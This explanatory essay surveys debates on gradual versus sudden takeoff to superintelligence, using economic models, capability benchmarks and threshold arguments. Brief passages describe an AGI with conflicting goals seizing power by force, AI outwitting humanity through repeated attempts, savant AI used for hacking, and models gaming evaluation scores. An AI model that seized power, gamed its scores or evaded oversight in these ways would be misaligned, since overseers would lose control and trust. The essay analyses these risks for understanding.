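# Gradual and Sudden Paths to Superintelligence

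## What distinguishes a gradual ascent from a sudden leap?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds people in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Nobody has built it, and researchers disagree about how it would arrive. Some expect AI to reach it over years, through many improvements of ordinary size. Others think a single advance could produce most of the gain. Much of the argument comes from people using "slow", "fast", "gradual" and "sudden" to mean different things.

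Narrow AI handles one task or a small family of tasks, as a chess program only plays chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most intellectual tasks, but researchers define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions. It also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound nearly the same.

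Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Its starting point is blurry because AI overtakes people at different tasks in different years, and one system can be far better than people at some tasks and clearly worse at others. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls such AIs "savant systems".

### Where the idea of a jump comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers now call this mechanism recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better successor.

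In a less often quoted part of the same passage, Good argued that building a machine with only ordinary human intellect would be uneconomical, because it was "fairly probable" that anyone who could do so could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no calculation there, but his reasoning appears in an earlier essay, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years to develop the human form. On this view, the hard part for engineers is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby could probably be built for many times that expense, and one with that of the baby Newton "and better" for a further small percentage.

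These are separate claims. The claim about cost concerns the distance between ordinary and extraordinary minds. If they lie close together from an engineer's point of view, a modest extra effort could carry AI from one to the other in a single step. The claim about an explosion concerns speed. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had happened before in any science, which could describe either a continuous path or a sudden jump. The same is true of Alan Turing's 1951 remark that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes the remark in a timeline of early arguments. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

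### How long it takes, and whether any step breaks the trend

Gradual and sudden takeoffs can differ in how long they last and in whether any single step departs from the earlier trend. These can vary independently, though people often treat them as one question.

Suppose AI developers have been releasing a new model every six months, and each one scores 5 points higher than the last on a hypothetical test, a gain of 10 points a year. Suppose also that superintelligence lies 100 points above AGI on this test.

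| Case | Points per release | Time between releases | Time to gain 100 points | Largest single step, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual ascent | 5 | Six months throughout | 10 years | Half a year |
| Rapid ascent | 5 | Six months at first, then a quarter shorter each time | About 2 years | Half a year |
| Sudden leap | 5, except that the third release adds 80 | Six months throughout | 2.5 years | 8 years |

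A gradual ascent is progress over years in which no step is far larger than the steps before it. A rapid ascent has no such step either, but progress that used to take years takes months. In the example, the last seventeen releases arrive within about ten months and together add as much progress as eight and a half years did at the old pace. A sudden leap, which many writers call a discontinuity, is a single step worth many years of progress at the previous rate.

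In the table, the leap takes longer overall than the rapid ascent, so total time alone does not show which path is sudden.

The two might feel much the same to people living through them. The research group AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, grants that a feedback loop in AI development would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would come only a little faster than the one before. But if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, it would look much like one. The two differ in their early releases. In the rapid ascent, the gaps between releases are already shrinking by the second release, whereas the first two releases before the leap look entirely normal.

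### Three ways to measure it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the fourth chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one. The scheme is easy to understand and useful to a government wondering whether it would have time to pass a law. But it does not describe the shape of a takeoff, so the rapid ascent and the sudden leap in the table both count as "moderate". AI Impacts also points out that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous, and duration is hard to measure without an agreed start and finish.

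In 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), proposed a test based on economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. He expects a slow takeoff because he thinks weaker AI, if it is useful, will already be transforming the economy for years before the most powerful AI exists. However, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a debate on the subject, reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

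World output has never doubled anywhere near that quickly. The *Takeoff speeds report* by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates that the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Davidson restates Christiano's idea as the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If doublings take 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913, a period that includes the Industrial Revolution, had ratios of roughly 2 to 3, and the five since were all below 2. His best guess for AI was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, with a more than 20% chance of one above 8.

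A takeoff that is "slow" in Christiano's sense can still be very fast. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI work substitutes perfectly for human work, so that world output is the sum of the two, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is one unit, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from one unit to three, which raises the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1/81 of human output. Total output therefore nearly doubled over those four years, from just over one unit to two, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the small shortfall. The takeoff counts as slow because this four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling, even though AI went from about 1% of human output to matching it in those four years.

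The writer Raemon objected to the label altogether in a post titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. The complaint seems right, because readers take "slow" to mean there will be extra time, when there may be less. Davidson notes that if the difficulty of building AGI stays fixed, a slower takeoff means that AGI arrives sooner, because the weaker systems along the way do more to speed up AI research.

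AI Impacts (2019) measures the break itself, in years of past progress. Its method takes the average rate of past progress, works out how many years of progress at that rate a new data point represents, and subtracts the years that actually passed. The 80-point release in the table represents eight years of progress and arrives after six months, so it scores seven and a half years. Because of the subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once shows no discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred.

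In an early example, computer chess, AI Impacts saw a discontinuity in 2007 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, worth a bit over five years of progress at previous rates. Its later case study of the same list, *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020), dated the jump to 2008, put it at four years of progress, and found no discontinuity worth more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. The discrepancy is small, but it is a reason for caution about the method, which requires someone to choose what to measure and how to extend the old trend. AI Impacts says it uses judgment to extend the trend.

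Of the three measures, this one comes closest to capturing the distinction between an ascent and a leap, but it does not measure how much a leap matters. A jump of eight years between AGI and superintelligence would not count as "substantial" on this scale, yet it could change the world far more than a jump of a hundred years in chess.

### A model of progress that is continuous and very fast

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) is the best-known attempt to quantify a rapid ascent. Davidson asked how many years would pass between the point when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and the point when it could take over all of them, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. This period starts earlier than Bostrom's, and Davidson thought the bigger disagreement was about the years before AI reaches human level.

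The calculation divides a distance by a speed. The distance is measured in "effective compute", meaning the computing power that goes into training an AI system, adjusted for software quality. If better algorithms get the same result from a tenth of the computation, effective compute has risen tenfold. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

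Better software, cheaper hardware and more spending all raise the speed. With human effort alone, crossing the gap takes about 8 years in a simple version of the model and about 12 in a more careful one. Davidson then let the AI systems in the model take over part of the research and part of the economy as they improved, which cut the time to about 5 years. When he ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, the median was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs under 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

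Davidson expected the next stage, from AGI to superintelligence, to take less than a year. AGI would multiply the research effort on AI software more than tenfold, and the efficiency of that software was already doubling roughly once a year.

Every quantity in Davidson's model rises along a curve without jumping, yet the whole change from partial automation to superintelligence takes only about four years at his central estimates. This refutes the assumption that continuous progress must leave plenty of time. The model is not evidence that progress will be continuous, because Davidson assumed that abilities improve continuously with research effort. He adjusted his personal estimates by eye to allow for discontinuities the model could not represent and for delays in training and deployment. The resulting range is wider than the model's, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 years and a 10% chance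 of more than 20.

The model's timeline is out of date. Its median year for AGI was 2043, but Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that the central estimates from prediction markets and models of this type had moved into the 2030s.

### What AI can do and how far it has spread

Christiano's test tracks the economy, while AI Impacts' chess example tracks ability, and one can change without the other. Davidson calls the economic change an impact takeoff and the change in ability a capabilities takeoff. He thought impact was probably the more important question, but harder to forecast.

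AI systems could become very capable long before they are widely used, because regulation, safety concerns and slow-moving firms could keep them out of most workplaces for decades. Electricity offers a precedent. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains across American manufacturing lagged its first adoption by two to four decades. They doubt the gap will be as long for AI, since companies can distribute software almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Even with rapid adoption, physical limits would constrain output. In the growth model that Davidson used, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed.

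Christiano's test is awkward for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Suppose ability climbs smoothly, but developers reach superintelligence before weaker systems have had four years to double the economy. If output then doubles within a year, the test classifies the takeoff as "fast", which a reader could easily mistake for a leap.

The use of AI can also change faster than its abilities. If firms adopt each new generation of AI more quickly than the last, the economic effects of several generations could arrive almost together, without a sudden jump in what the systems can do. In an extreme case described by Davidson, regulators keep AI out of the economy almost entirely, so economic growth looks normal until an AGI whose goals conflict with those of its developers takes power by force.

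## Can superhuman narrow abilities add up to superintelligence?

The definition of takeoff assumes that AI is at some point roughly as able as a person, but there may be no recognisable moment when this is true. Schneider (2024) argues in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that AI could become superintelligent without ever having a human-like mix of strengths and weaknesses.

Schneider disputes the common view that AGI must come first and then quickly improve itself into a superintelligence. She uses "strict AGI" for a system whose cognitive abilities match a normal person's so closely that its behaviour would not reveal it as a machine. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are much broader than a chess program. They handle almost any subject, and many work with pictures and speech as well as text. But they are not strict AGI, because their abilities don't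 match a normal person's. They can write ten pages in seconds and draw on much of the internet to answer a question. They also make up facts, agree too readily with users, repeat biases in their training data and sometimes behave erratically, in ways that normal adults mostly don't. This mix makes them what Schneider calls savant systems.

Suppose developers repair these faults one by one. They would have no reason to slow the system's recall to human speed just to meet a definition. When they fix the last serious fault, the system would already be far better than people at everything else, and it would never have matched the human profile of abilities. Anyone waiting for a human-like machine as a warning sign would therefore not see one.

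This argument works against a strict definition of AGI but has less force against looser ones. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a looser one in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might go from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They count a system as AGI if it reaches the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of them. By that definition, AI does pass through AGI, once enough of its weak abilities become average. Schneider also doesn't show that all the faults will disappear. She allows that AI might stay deficient in reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality, and her broader term "hyperintelligence" covers both savant systems and superintelligence.

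### Is there a single scale of intelligence?

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, go further and deny that anyone can rank minds on one line from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system is more general when it can do this across a wider range of goals and environments. But there are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list them or decide how much each counts.

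Which of two systems is more capable overall can depend on how their abilities are weighted. Suppose system A scores 95 at proving theorems and 40 at interpreting pictures, while system B scores 70 at both. If the two abilities count equally, B is ahead by 70 to 67.5. If proofs count double, A is ahead by about 77 to 70. Neither weighting is the correct one, and real systems differ in thousands of abilities.

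Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider the objection that AI must be level with people overall before it can surpass them, just as a hiker must pass the three-quarter mark to reach the summit, whatever the route. They accept the logic but deny that intelligence has a well-defined equivalent of either point. They also expect people to keep an advantage in some areas because AI's architecture differs from ours, so they think hyperintelligence "a much likelier outcome" than AI that beats people at virtually everything.

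Even if abilities have no common scale, "superintelligence" still names a definite endpoint to a large extent, because two minds can be compared one ability at a time. If an AI scores higher than people on every ability in a list, it also has the higher total however the abilities are weighted. The word "nearly" in "nearly every kind of intellectual work" causes difficulty, because if people are ahead in even one ability, giving that ability enough weight puts them ahead overall. The number of exceptions also depends on how finely the list is divided, since "seeing" could be one ability or twenty. So there would be clear cases of superintelligence, but probably no exact date on which a takeoff ended.

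Genewein and colleagues do offer a scale with an end. The Legg-Hutter score, named after two AI researchers, adds up an agent's performance on every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × expected reward on the task

Here K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer can calculate either the score or AIXI. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, so choosing a language brings back some of the arbitrariness that Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain about.

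Genewein and colleagues set a practical bar for superintelligence rather than using the score literally. A system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Because it has to do this on "virtually all" tasks, the boundary is still vague in the same way, but the bar is high enough that the vagueness would rarely matter.

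The weaker part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case is their forecast that people will keep an advantage in some area. A different architecture is a good reason to expect different mistakes, but a much weaker reason to expect people to stay ahead, because a system can make errors no person would make and still make fewer errors than people do.

### How uneven AI is in late 2026

AI's greatest strength at present is probably mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize, and until this year mathematicians had solved only one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated solution to a second, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow and had been open for roughly 90 years. The proof shows that a fluid that starts out smooth, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity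 (a point where the equations break down) in finite time.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day.

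AI's ability is uneven even within mathematics. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI tried its model on all six open Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and the model solved one. Alpöge's proof took months of repeated work with expert guidance. Torres reports that Konstantin Kakaes, writing in Quanta Magazine, contrasted this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

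Models of the same generation still make mistakes on questions that take a person about a minute. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a test from 544 such questions. One task is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that each tested one elementary skill, and kept a question if any of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They wrote close variants of each question by changing names, the order of clauses or details of the picture. Four people attempted each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of them solved. After further checks, 136 families of four questions remained.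 Eighteen models then answered every question six times, without tools.

The five best models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. A stricter measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Small error rates add up quickly over sixteen answers, so Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on sixteen. Across all the models, about three-quarters of wrong answers were visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects.

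The human results don't show that people are more reliable than AI at simple tasks. On the questions that survived the filtering, people were right 90.8% of the time, and twelve of the models beat that on a single try. Nobody gave people the sixteen-answer test, but their average on it could hardly have exceeded 90.8%, because getting all sixteen right includes getting the original question right. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%, with a margin of error of 4.3 points, is therefore at least about level with the human testers, even though the selection process favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept questions that models had failed and people had mostly solved.

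The exam does show that people and AI find different things hard. The human testers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The testers easily counted objects and read text in images, which were among the models' weakest skills. Across 19 skills, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the skills that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. This pattern fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's description of AI as a strange kind of intelligence. The results fit their forecast less well, because the best model makes mistakes no more often than people do, even though its mistakes are strange.

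### Filling in the weak abilities

The most direct route from a savant system to superintelligence is to keep fixing its weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues list four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could run in parallel: more computing power and data with larger models, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves AI. The first two could also strengthen weak abilities before AGI. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute, the measure Davidson used, has been growing about tenfold a year. But they also report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods lack something needed for AGI, such as the ability to keep learning after training.

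The exam results cover successive releases of the same models, so they give some evidence on whether the gaps are closing. The four in this table all came out between late July and late November 2026.

| Score on the exam | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single try | 96.8% | 97.8% | 85.7% | 93.4% |
| Sixteen correct in a row | 83.4% | 92.4% | 49.7% | 73.7% |
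| The same, vision only | 73.9% | 90.2% | 30.5% | 62.4% |
| The same, spatial questions only | 84.0% | 90.1% | 33.4% | 74.3% |
| The same, mathematics and algorithms only | 92.5% | 98.3% | 70.8% | 83.3% |
| The same, reasoning and language only | 88.9% | 88.9% | 81.5% | 83.3% |

The largest gains came where the models were weakest. Between the two GPT releases, the share of vision families that the model failed to answer consistently fell from 26% to 10%. Claude Fable's 24-point gain is also real, although about two of those points came from technical improvements such as fewer needless refusals. Scores on reasoning and language barely changed, but that category has only 18 families, so one or two persistently hard questions could explain the result.

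Letting a model think for longer improves its weak abilities much less than its strong ones. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its sixteen-answer score on mathematics and algorithms rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, while its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The later releases must have improved in some other way.

So the gaps that this exam measures are closing within months. But the exam consists of short questions with definite answers, and many of current AI's weaknesses are in work that takes weeks or requires learning on the job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium problem but can't be his video editor. One such weakness can hold back a whole piece of work even when every other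 ability is superhuman.

### Combining specialised systems

A second possibility is that a collection of systems becomes good at everything, even though no single system does. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed this idea in 2019 as "Comprehensive AI Services". He imagined a growing stock of AI services, each with a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones when a task came up that no existing service could do. In time, the collection could do everything people want, at a superhuman level, without any one system having all the abilities or pursuing broad goals of its own.

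Genewein and colleagues describe several ways such a collective might form. A developer could design one, or it could grow out of a market in which AI agents buy and sell each other's work. It could also take the form of a fully automated company. Human organisations need layers of managers because people can only talk to a few others at a time, but an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues count a collective as a superintelligence if its joint performance is high enough.

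A group can outperform its members because they work in parallel or because they are good at different things. The Navier–Stokes proof shows how much parallel work can achieve. The Pioneer reports that the effort grew from roughly 100 agents to as many as 10,000 at once, and that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over about 88 hours. But all of them relied on the same internal OpenAI model. Genewein and colleagues note that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, with one general model given different instructions. They consider it an open question how much such groups can gain beyond working in parallel.

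Ten thousand copies of a model share its blind spots, and different models share them too. In one family of four spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models from three companies failed the same question, although they rarely failed the other three.

Pooling answers helps when a model's errors are random. If a model is right five times out of six and its errors are independent, a majority vote of three tries is right about 93% of the time instead of 83%. Voting doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong. Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, such questions accounted for roughly half of the shortfall on the sixteen-answer measure, and intermittent errors accounted for the rest. Voting could therefore remove at most about half of the shortfall. To remove the other half, the collection would have to contain a system that can do what the others can't,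 or be able to build one.

### Using a strength in AI research to improve everything else

If AI became superhuman at AI research alone, it could in principle build the abilities it still lacked, since building them is itself intellectual work. In November 2026, Patel argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that this is likely to happen within a few years.

The argument's first premise is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answers. Developers can then train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward correct solutions without people having to judge each one. Mathematics is the clearest case. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and in 2026 they solved the Millennium problem.

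Patel then argues that AI research is also largely checkable. One standard measure is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which a computer can score exactly. Other measures might be how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Finally, Patel thinks that discoveries in AI research tend to apply to many tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it turned out to work for writing and generating images too. If all this is right, a narrow strength in AI research would lead to improvements in nearly every other ability.

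This is a change of mind from Patel (2025), who wrote in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if AI were really close to learning as people do, training on checkable outcomes would be doomed. In the newer argument, models trained this way need not learn like people themselves, as long as they can help invent systems that do.

Some evidence suggests that the process has begun. Patel cites METR, an evaluation organisation that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as it had a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. By Anthropic's own count, Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

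The philosopher Toby Ord objects that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. He sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either, and that these abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, whereas AI companies mainly want a method that works, so trying a vast number of ideas is more useful to them. This reply is reasonable for improvements to existing methods, but less convincing if AI still lacks something fundamental, because then someone has to work out what is missing. For now, people do this. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its AI can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

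Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answered later that month, thinks he has skipped the hard part, which is finding a score worth improving. A model may also learn to raise a score without gaining the ability it stands for. Patel points to the measures already mentioned, and adds that most improvements in training data have come from better filtering and from artificial data, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects. But a precise score can still miss important weaknesses. The best models scored 96% to 98% on easy questions in standard tests, and only a new kind of measurement revealed their inconsistency. Genewein and colleagues call this the "Evaluation Problem" and think it could be one of the main practical barriers, since self-improvement might stall if good feedback doesn't grow as fast as ability.

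AI is also uneven at AI research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures from November. The company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models.

Patel's claim that discoveries are general also deserves some caution. Patel cites methods that let models reason at length, which began with school mathematics and simple programming and then spread to other fields. But extra reasoning barely improved Gemini 4 Carbon's vision. The successive GPT and Claude releases support the claim better because they improved at vision and mathematics together, though the companies may have worked on vision separately.

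In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a discussion between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two, still gives it around a 20% chance, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

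## Can steady improvement in separate abilities have sudden effects?

A savant system could improve for years and change little outside the fields where it is already strong, until one more improvement of ordinary size changes a great deal. This can happen because a few remaining weaknesses were holding back everything else, or because a small advantage decides who wins some contests. Other jumps are only apparent and come from the scale people use to measure progress.

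### The last weak links

Imagine a research project that takes a team 100 days, in steps that must follow one another. An AI system takes over some of the steps and does them much faster, while the people's steps take as long as before. The speedup for the whole project is:

speedup = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI does, and s is how many times faster AI does that share than people would. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that must run in sequence limit the benefit of extra processors.

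| Share of the work automated | Days the project takes (s = 100) | Speedup (s = 100) | Speedup (s = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 100 | 1,000 |

With s = 100, automating the first 90% of the work makes the project about nine times as fast. Automating the remaining 10% makes it about eleven times as fast again, and the final percentage point alone doubles the speed. While people still do a tenth of the work, making the AI ten times faster barely speeds up the project. A savant system may therefore have little effect until its last deficits disappear. The tasks it can't do are the weak links, which hold back the result even when everything else is strong.

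AI research still seems to be on the flat part of this curve. Even if the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that Claude was leading in August took no time, and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

The share f can rise suddenly, because one missing ability can affect many tasks. Patel, for example, finds that current models lack a basic learning ability. If this weakness kept AI out of 35% of a company's work, a new release that fixed only this one ability could raise f from 60% to 95%, and the speedup would go from about 2.5 times to 17 times.

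AI may also take over tasks in groups. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents an economic model in which passing work between people and AI is costly, so firms can benefit from giving AI several consecutive steps. The return on improving AI at one step then depends on how well it does the steps around it, and a firm may automate a whole chain at once.

For example, suppose a job has five one-hour steps, and checking the AI's work takes an hour however many steps it has done. Handing over a single step saves nothing. Handing over all five saves time only if the AI gets every step right often enough, since otherwise a person has to redo the job. At 70% reliability per step, the job takes 5.2 hours on average, longer than the five hours it takes without AI. At 90% it takes about 3 hours, and at 98% about an hour and a half. The AI saves no time until its reliability per step passes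 roughly 72%, even if it has been improving steadily.

### What would soften the effect

People whose work AI has taken over can move to the tasks that remain, which makes the final jump in speed smaller. Suppose the 100-day project has ten equal steps, each done by a different specialist, and AI takes over nine of them at 100 times human speed. If the tenth specialist works alone, the project takes 10.9 days, and automating the last step would make it about eleven times faster. If all ten can share the last step equally, the project takes 1.9 days. It is then already about 53 times faster than it was originally, and automating the last step would not quite double its speed.

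This works only if the others can learn the remaining work and divide it up. Ten people can check a pile of documents faster than one, but they may not choose a good hypothesis any faster. Firms can sometimes work around a step they do poorly. For example, if nobody can tell which experiment is worth running, they can run a thousand cheap ones. An AI that can't do a step alone may still help a person do it faster.

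Economists have used weak links to explain why AI might change the whole economy slowly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, and the tasks people still do limit total output. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Jones and Tonetti forecast that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

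The result depends heavily on how fast automation spreads. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI in research, contrasts this result with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which runaway growth is still possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti draw on American economic history, in which no single technology could take over most tasks at once, so that history is a weak guide to what would happen if AI overcame its last general weakness.

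The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects no such moment. He predicts that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs won't cause a discontinuity. AI can take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task, but people will keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He points to software engineering, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. These companies still need engineers and ship new software only moderately faster.

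The software example is good evidence that a job is more than its list of tasks. It also fits the formula, by which automating all coding could at most double an engineer's speed if coding was half of the work. But we can't infer from it whether AI will remain unable to do the work in between. Narayanan himself says that the precedent is no guarantee, and that AI building AI in a fully closed loop could upset the balance between people and machines.

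Weak links also delay benefits more than they prevent harm, so a savant system could be dangerous long before it transforms the economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, damaging one link can do great harm. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

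### When slow progress crosses a threshold

Some of the most important questions about AI have yes-or-no answers, such as whether it can outwit us. People who worry about sudden danger argue that the answer could change suddenly from no to yes even if AI's intelligence rises slowly.

Chess ratings can be used to calculate how quickly steady improvement changes results. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year on a champion who never improves. Ignoring draws, its chance of winning a single game takes about 15 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Its chance of winning most of a 101-game match rises from 10% to 90% in less than two years. The program improves at the same rate in both cases, but a small advantage in each game adds up over a long match.

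*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The claim is about matches rather than single games. In 2016 the champion Lee Sedol lost his match against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo but won one of the five games.

Outwitting humanity would be less clear-cut than winning at Go. People vary widely in ability and will have AI tools too, so AI wouldn't face a single opponent with a fixed skill level. Dangerous abilities such as hacking, persuasion and AI research might mature at different times, which would give people a chance to study one before the next arrived. But the last ability needed might arrive when the others were already very strong. And an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt to break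 into a system has a 0.1% chance of working, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, though early failures might alert the defenders.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also worked on *The Problem*, compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Adding a little uranium might raise it from 0.99 to 1.01 without changing the individual collisions. If the reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, then after 500 generations there are about 7 with a factor of 0.99 and about 145,000 with a factor of 1.01.

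The analogy holds best for recursive self-improvement, which is also a feedback loop. Progress accelerates if each round of improvement makes a larger one possible and fades if each makes only a smaller one possible, and a slight difference in the inputs could determine which happens. Getting better at translation doesn't create this feedback for an AI unless the improvement also helps with AI research.

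Even with feedback, crossing the threshold need not look abrupt. After ten generations, the two reactions still have similar numbers of neutrons, about 900 and 1,100. In a bomb, 500 generations would take a few millionths of a second, whereas one round of AI development can take months. The time each generation takes is central to Toby Ord's model of self-improvement. Physicists can also measure how neutrons behave and calculate in advance how much uranium is enough. Nobody can do this for AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know where the thresholds are.

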